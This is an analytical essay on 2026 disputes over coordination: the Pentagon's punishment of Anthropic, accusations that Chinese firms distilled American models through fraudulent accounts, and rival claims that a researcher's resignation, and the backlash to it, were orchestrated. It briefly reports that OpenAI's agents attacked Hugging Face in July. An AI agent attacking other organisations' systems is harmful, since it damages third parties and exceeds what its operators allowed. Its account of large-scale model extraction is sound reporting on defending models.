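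Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for forcing companies to supply essential goods, if Anthropic refused. It is hard to believe he considered the same product both essential and too dangerous to use. The judge concluded that the government was on "parallel tracks", with some people negotiating a contract while others prepared a public punishment. This fits the model of government as bargaining between officials better than that of a single plan.

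The judge also relied on timing, noting that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hegseth had already set the deadline, so a private refusal could have led to the same announcement on the same day. Michael's memo is better evidence of retaliation, because he gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk.

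A second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed about the risk when Anthropic challenged a related decision made under a different law. On 25 September, two of the three judges held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

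Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon had promised anything to OpenAI, which wasn't a party. If the security justification was false, a hidden motive is more probable, but retaliation fits the evidence without a promise to OpenAI. Amodei had more reason than anyone to suspect such a promise. In a leaked internal memo, he accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies" about their safety terms. But in the passages that the judge quoted or summarized, he blamed Anthropic's treatment on its failure to support Trump, its support for regulation and its refusal to give up its limits.

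### Accusations of model copying

The second sequence concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and say Chinese developers have done so on a large scale.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened |
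|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | Accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China |
| 12 February | Google | Reported attempts to copy its Gemini model, one of which used over 100,000 prompts, without naming a Chinese company |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
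| 6 April | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Bloomberg reported that they were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group |
| 23 April | White House | Accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, and promised to share information with American companies |
| July | Chinese officials | Reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States |
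| 8 September | Three US security agencies | Named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in a joint advisory |

OpenAI's memo and Google's report came out on the same day, but they addressed different audiences and made different claims. Google's report mentioned companies and researchers around the world, while OpenAI's memo focused on DeepSeek. A jointly planned campaign against China would probably have produced more similar accusations. The timing could also have a common cause, because the Munich Security Conference opened the next day and many people expected a new DeepSeek model around the Lunar New Year.

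Anthropic published its accusation 11 days later, the day before Amodei met Hegseth. The meeting could at most have affected the date, because Anthropic described about 16 million exchanges with Claude, which must have taken a long time to find and sort. The timing could have helped Anthropic, which was facing a Pentagon ultimatum, by reminding people that it was defending American technology.

Some AI companies openly coordinate on how to detect copying of their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI confirmed that it took part in the exchange through the Frontier Model Forum. This coordination resembles the sharing of information about cyberattacks that US antitrust officials approved in 2014.

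A joint lobbying campaign would need something more, such as a shared draft, an agreed list of demands or a decision about which company would approach which part of the government. No such document is public. Each company also had its own reason to complain, because cheap Chinese models were taking its customers. Anthropic argued that distillation strengthened the case for chip export controls, which it had long supported. Joint lobbying is generally legal, so the companies would have had less reason to hide a campaign than a price-fixing deal, although a campaign might still have embarrassed them.

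The government's statements look like the result of ordinary reporting by industry. OpenAI's memo came ten weeks before the White House memo and almost seven months before the advisory. Anthropic used the phrase "industrial-scale" in February, the White House in April, and the agencies in September. This suggests that officials had read the companies' complaints or each other's statements, but people can repeat a useful phrase without planning anything together.

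The repeated phrase is also a reason not to count the accusations as separate evidence. Only Anthropic can see which accounts sent prompts to Claude, so the agencies may have relied partly on its data. They may also have had their own intelligence, such as intercepted messages from inside the Chinese companies, which would make the advisory substantial new evidence. If they only repeated what the American companies had told them, the advisory mainly shows that officials found the companies credible.

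### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic had called it legitimate in its own accusation. But the American companies object to fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the officials didn't address in their reply. They would be about equally likely to reply this way whether or not the six companies used fake accounts, so the reply is hardly evidence either way. The officials also may not know how a private company collected its training data.

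Anthropic said that accounts linked to DeepSeek had synchronized traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. Unrelated customers might ask similar questions at similar times, but they would rarely share a payment method. These details would be more useful if outsiders could check them. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies, accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, or roughly 1%. An article that mentions only DeepSeek and the total would mislead readers about DeepSeek's share.

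Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the Chinese companies' training records would be much better evidence than either account.

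The six companies all had limited access to advanced chips and could save money by learning from a stronger model. These circumstances gave each company a reason to use the same technique, so their shared use of it is no sign that they planned it together. An outsider who explains the American complaints by shared incentives should be willing to explain the Chinese companies' conduct the same way.

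### Public records of contact

In both sequences, the most useful missing evidence is about who contacted whom, and when. American law makes some of it public:

| Record | When it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying disclosures | 20 days after the end of each quarter | Dates of contacts, names of officials and what anyone said |
| Pentagon contract notices | The same day for large awards, and after about 90 days in the public database | Classified contracts and the history of negotiations |
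| White House visitor logs | Only if the president chooses to publish them, or years after the president leaves office | Phone calls, messages and meetings elsewhere |
| Freedom-of-information releases | 20 working days by law, but often months or years in practice | Classified material, trade secrets and much internal discussion |
| Sworn declarations | Often within weeks of a lawsuit | Anything the lawsuit isn't about |

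OpenAI's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 was due on 20 April. Such a report can show that a company's lobbyists contacted the Defense Department at some point between January and March, but not whether they did so before or after Michael's alarm about Anthropic. It can also omit the most important conversations, because a chief executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying generally doesn't count as a lobbyist. If Altman called Michael, the report might not show it.

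Contract notices record only the end of a negotiation. Readers couldn't have learned from the notice for OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025 when the talks began. A supplier may also have no contract of its own. The military used Claude partly through a contract with another company, so someone who searched only for Anthropic's name could have missed that use.

White House visitor logs are currently little help. Presidents Obama and Biden published most of theirs after a few months, but Trump stopped the practice in 2017. Under the law on presidential records, the public can start requesting logs from his current term in January 2034. Even complete logs would miss meetings held outside the White House. In 2010, the *New York Times* reported that Obama's officials often met lobbyists at a nearby coffee shop.

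A freedom-of-information request for Michael's calendar and his emails with OpenAI from December to March could settle when the talks began. Such requests work only for federal agencies, not Congress or private companies, so nobody could use one to get the House committee's correspondence with OpenAI or the minutes of the Frontier Model Forum. An agency can also black out a company's confidential business information, which might include the terms it offered.

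A meeting just before a suspicious decision would not prove much by itself. If Michael's office talked to OpenAI once every two weeks on average, at random times, about 39% of weeks would include at least one conversation. A request should therefore cover several months and include other companies. A sudden series of calls with OpenAI alone, starting before Anthropic's refusal, would be much better evidence of a plan to replace Anthropic than one meeting in late February.

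Sworn declarations were the fastest and most detailed of these records in the Pentagon case. Michael signed two in March, within about two weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit, and had to explain some of the accusations in his memo. For example, he had written that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. He said this referred to a December meeting where Anthropic had told the department it would have to call for permission to make an exception to the company's limits. Lying in a declaration is a crime, but a witness can still choose what to mention, and Michael did not need to recount his talks with OpenAI.

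## Rival claims of orchestration after a resignation at Anthropic

Disclosure laws apply to lobbyists and contractors, but not to a researcher who quits and posts about it. On 8 September 2026, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. By the end of the month, some commentators were saying that the AI safety movement had orchestrated his post, and others that the AI industry had orchestrated the backlash against it. Both sides relied on much the same kinds of evidence, so anyone who accepts one claim should check whether the same reasoning would also prove the other.

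### The post and the warnings that followed

Coxon had trained models at OpenAI for about three years before he joined Anthropic that summer. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post got more than 100 million views within days. Other researchers had said similar things to far fewer people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million.

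Some of Coxon's former colleagues then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Amodei's essay on pacing AI development came out on the fourth day.

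### The claim that a movement planned it

President Trump made the broadest charge. On 14 September he posted that "there is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was responding to AI executives who wanted more government oversight, and he did not name an organizer in the posts that ABC News quoted. Opposition to data centers was also so widespread that it did not need an organizer. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. A small group could have encouraged these opinions, but people who pay electricity bills could also have formed them on their own.

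Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) has a more detailed theory. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, describes AI safety as a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidize journalists who cover the risks. The resulting fear, it argues, strengthens demands to give evaluators more power. Much of the evidence concerns people's careers. For example, Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 proposed restrictions on Trump's Facebook posts, advised an OpenAI grant program in 2023.

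Such a system could exist without anyone arranging it. Evaluators want work, reporters want stories and donors want attention for their cause, so each has a reason to take part whatever the others intend. The foundation could be right that these incentives lead people to exaggerate the danger, but that would not show whether anyone planned Coxon's resignation.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, made the most specific claim about Coxon. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, wrote that the resignation seemed to be "part of a well orchestrated media manipulation strategy by an organized ideological group". He gave several pieces of evidence:

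- In 2021, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022, Coxon reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship program of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which pays for much of the effective altruism movement.
- 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group that the same donors support, has long told people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.
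- Coxon told *Time* that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about the dangers of AI.

The scholarship figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel calls the exact amount "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Even if the figure is right, people who quit AI companies over the risk of extinction often come from this movement, so many of them would have such a grant in their past even if they acted alone. If 30% of them would, compared with 60% of people in a directed campaign, the grant doubles the odds of a campaign. An observer who initially thought a campaign was 5% likely should raise that estimate to about 10%.

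The ties are better evidence against the popular story that an ordinary programmer suddenly became frightened by his work. If Goertzel is right about the dates, Coxon moved in circles concerned about AI risk before he worked on large language models. That would make it harder to treat his alarm as a fresh discovery from inside Anthropic, but it has less bearing on whether he was sincere. Goertzel concedes that his fears seem "heartfelt".

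Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which people can cite as evidence of orchestration whatever effect Coxon's warning had. They can say that he gained if the warning made Anthropic's technology sound powerful, and so valuable, or that the movement proved its independence from the company if the warning frightened off customers and investors. If a theory would have counted either outcome as confirmation, the one that happened doesn't support it.

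### A report about a public relations firm

The claim that Coxon had professional help originated in an article by Pirate Wires, a technology publication founded by Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026), the publication's 24 September post announcing the article, cited "familiar sources" who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said that he was not working with any third parties. One source "who had direct knowledge" added that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for the prominent safety advocate Nate Soares, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

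The sources are anonymous, and neither Coxon nor the firm seems to have confirmed the report, so it should count as unconfirmed.

The two parts of the report would also mean different things if true. Somebody whose post reaches 100 million people gets more interview requests than one person can answer, so hiring help afterwards is unremarkable. Coxon's denial could have been true when he made it, if the firm started work later. Booking Soares before the announcement would be stronger evidence of coordination, because it would suggest that the firm knew the date. But Soares had co-written a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence and gave interviews regularly, so his bookings could have overlapped with the resignation by chance. The dates on the firm's emails to producers would help settle this.

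### Coxon's account and the unplanned spread

Coxon wrote in his announcement, "This is not a marketing stunt". *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he also told Axios he would not profit if his warnings raised Anthropic's market value, because he had left before his shares vested. His statement about the shares is believable because Anthropic could easily have contradicted it if it were false. It removes one financial motive, and leaving a valuable stake behind is some evidence of sincerity. But sincere people can plan publicity too, and they may be more willing to do so than people motivated only by money.

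Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took a middle position two days after the post. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) called the episode "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. Lambert guesses that Coxon also told AI safety groups in advance, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert calls normal practice. On the same day, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had refused to sign its exit agreement. Lambert admits that together these events look like a well-executed campaign, but thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread.

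The podcast is weaker evidence of orchestration than it seems. If well-known AI critics appeared on large shows about twice a week that year, a quarter of days would have had such an appearance.

Each post on X has an identification number that encodes when it went up, and the numbers in Lambert's links put the start of Coxon's thread at about 8:04 p.m. in Washington. Hubinger's post came 83 minutes later. That was enough time to read the thread and write a reply without advance notice, although a colleague may well have known that Coxon was leaving. Lambert suggests that the people told in advance could have included politicians, and links to a post by Senator Bernie Sanders that went up about 15 hours after Coxon's, at 11:14 the next morning. Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development and needed no prompting to comment on the day's biggest AI story. An aide could have held back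 a prepared post until morning, but the delay is slight evidence against advance notice.

Planning also doesn't explain the size of the reaction well. If the movement had a reliable method for making resignations famous, it is odd that Sharma's, seven months earlier, got about 1% of the views. Lichtenberg points to changes in between that made many more people ready to listen. Several polls found that public opinion on data centers turned negative in February and March, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

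Lichtenberg adds a mechanism that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Small differences at the start, such as which large account reposts first, can decide whether a cascade begins. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right, nor are they evidence of a plot. But Kuran and Sunstein also described activists who try to start cascades on purpose, so the best explanation of this case is probably a planned launch followed by an unplanned spread.

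### The mirror claim about the backlash

On 25 September, Johnston (2026) accused the other side of orchestration in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. Johnston sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had existed for a long time and spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston described the result as "a concerted messaging campaign pushed heavily by figures closely linked to the AI industry".

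The accounts included those of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. Johnston reports that Andreessen Horowitz funds some of the political advocacy and the podcast has ties to Innovation Council Action and the White House.

Johnston also has an interest in this dispute. He runs The Midas Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where the analysis appeared. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group for information about its funders as part of the litigation with Musk. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, just as Goertzel's work on building AI doesn't make his claims about Coxon wrong.

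Johnston also concedes two points that weaken the case. Some of the heaviest critics, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype. Many well-funded groups were also trying to get their own message about AI risk to the public.

By October those groups were doing better than their opponents in campaign funding. Leading the Future, which opposed regulation, had started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), and political committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Brockman's donation also shows that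 it is too broad to suspect "the industry" of coordinating, since OpenAI's president helped fund a group that opposed regulation while the company's chief executive was asking for it.

A more basic problem is that the method picked out accounts because they had promoted the attacks, so it was bound to find that they promoted them. The spike is also unsurprising, because the resignation gave every critic of AI safety something to criticize on the same day. Four days later, Amodei's essay gave them something else to criticize by proposing outside evaluators. Johnston says this probably explains the new attacks on METR, which evaluates AI models. To show that industry-linked accounts drove the backlash, we would need to know how much of it came from everybody else.

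Later evidence of payments is stronger. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that somebody had probably paid more than 80 influencers over more than a year to link to articles that favored the AI industry. Some of these articles attacked "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, which was also on Johnston's list in September.

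If the report is right, some criticism that looked spontaneous was advertising. Johnston had inferred this in January in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), from suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers about a bill on chip exports. The November investigation supports that hypothesis with new evidence, although it comes from the same publication. Payments for posts about chips make it more likely that someone also paid for the backlash against Coxon, but they do not prove it.

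### Money, belief, publicity and direction

Both accusations treat four findings as if they were one. People can share a funder, share a belief, help one another with publicity, or take direction about what to say, and each needs its own evidence:

| Finding | Coxon's warning | The backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funding | A scholarship in 2022, according to a secondhand account of filings | Andreessen Horowitz funds some of the political groups involved |
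| Shared belief | Open and well documented | Open and well documented |
| Help with publicity | An arranged newspaper exclusive, and an unconfirmed report about a public relations firm | Industry-linked groups and the White House amplified the attacks |
| Direction of what people said | No public evidence | No public evidence for the September posts, but probable payments for other posts |

Shared funding is easy to misread because donors look for people who already agree with them. A scholarship for people who care about the long-term future will go to people who worry about extinction, and a fund that opposes regulation will support groups that oppose it. In both cases the belief may have come before the money. It helps to ask whether the person would have said the same thing without the money. Coxon had lucrative jobs at two AI companies and gave up unvested shares in one, so a scholarship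 from four years earlier is a poor explanation for what Coxon said.

People with similar views who read the same news will often make similar arguments within hours, even without coordinating. This applies to both safety researchers and investors who read Coxon's post.

Help with publicity does involve contact, but it affects how many people hear a message rather than its content. It can also happen in the open. On the day Trump called AI risk a hoax, he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a podcast recording, and they agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Secret contact isn't needed to explain why their messages matched that day.

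Direction means that somebody else decides what a person says or when. Good evidence of it would be a script, a draft with someone else's edits, a payment for each post, or an instruction to wait. The probable payments to influencers are the closest to such evidence. Nothing similar has been reported about Coxon, and the reported help from DEY. would not count unless the firm also told him what to say. Anyone who calls the backlash a directed campaign because its members share donors should say the same of Coxon's warning, but the evidence does not yet support either conclusion.

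### How researchers detect coordinated accounts

Public posts can help test whether accounts worked together. Researchers record what each account shared and when, then compare every pair of accounts. Suppose one account shared 20 different links, another shared 30, and 12 were the same. A common measure of similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 12/√(20 × 30), or 0.49. Researchers can do the same with copied sentences or reposts, and can count only matches that occur within a minute or so of each other. They often give less weight to links that many people shared, because two accounts that both link to an obscure blog have more in common than two that both link to the *Wall Street Journal*.

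The scores mean little without a baseline for how similar ordinary users are when they discuss the same subject during the same period. Researchers should flag only pairs that are far more similar than that. In 2025, Ozgur Can Seckin and colleagues published a dataset for this purpose. It covers 26 influence campaigns that a social media platform had identified and, for comparison, more than 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time.

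Big news produces false positives because it makes unconnected people post the same thing at once. If 50 strangers each share the same article once, at random times over 24 hours, about two of the 1,225 possible pairs will post within a minute of each other. If they all share it in the hour after it comes out, about 40 pairs will. Compared with a baseline from an ordinary day, these strangers would look like a network. Researchers can reduce the problem by requiring repeated matches over several weeks, including weeks without big news.

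Two studies show how well such methods can work. In 2022, David Schoch and colleagues studied the hidden political campaigns in a large database that Twitter had released. On average, 74% of the accounts in each campaign had posted or reposted the same content as another account in the campaign at almost the same time. This behavior was negligible among ordinary users in the comparison groups. But Twitter had already caught these campaigns, and the ones it missed may have been more careful. Language models can now reword one message in thousands of ways, so matching text is probably a less reliable sign of coordination than it was.

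In 2025, Manita Pote and colleagues presented a study of coordinated attacks in the replies to a person's tweets. Their model for recognizing the attacking accounts had an AUC of 0.97, which means it gives a randomly chosen attacker a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary replier 97% of the time.

Even with a score this high, the share of flagged accounts that are attackers depends on how common attackers are. A model with this score might catch 85% of attackers while wrongly flagging 5% of other people. If 100 of the 10,000 accounts that replied to Coxon were part of an attack, the model would flag 85 of them along with 495 ordinary users, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts would be attackers. If half of the 10,000 were part of an attack, about 94% of the flagged accounts would be attackers.

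Even a correct result would not show whether the people reposting were helping with publicity or following directions. Members of a group chat who see "please share this" may all repost within a minute, and so may paid influencers with a script. People who get a phone notification whenever a friend posts can produce the same pattern without being asked.

Neither Goertzel nor Johnston reports a comparison of this kind. Part of the reason may be cost, since X ended free data access for academic researchers in 2023. Someone with access could compare the accounts that reposted Coxon in the first hour, and separately the accounts on Johnston's list, with users who post about AI policy equally often. August would be a better month to examine than September, because August had no resignation to react to. If accounts in either set kept sharing the same obscure links within minutes of each other that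 month, and the comparison users did not, that would be much better evidence of coordination than the spike in September.
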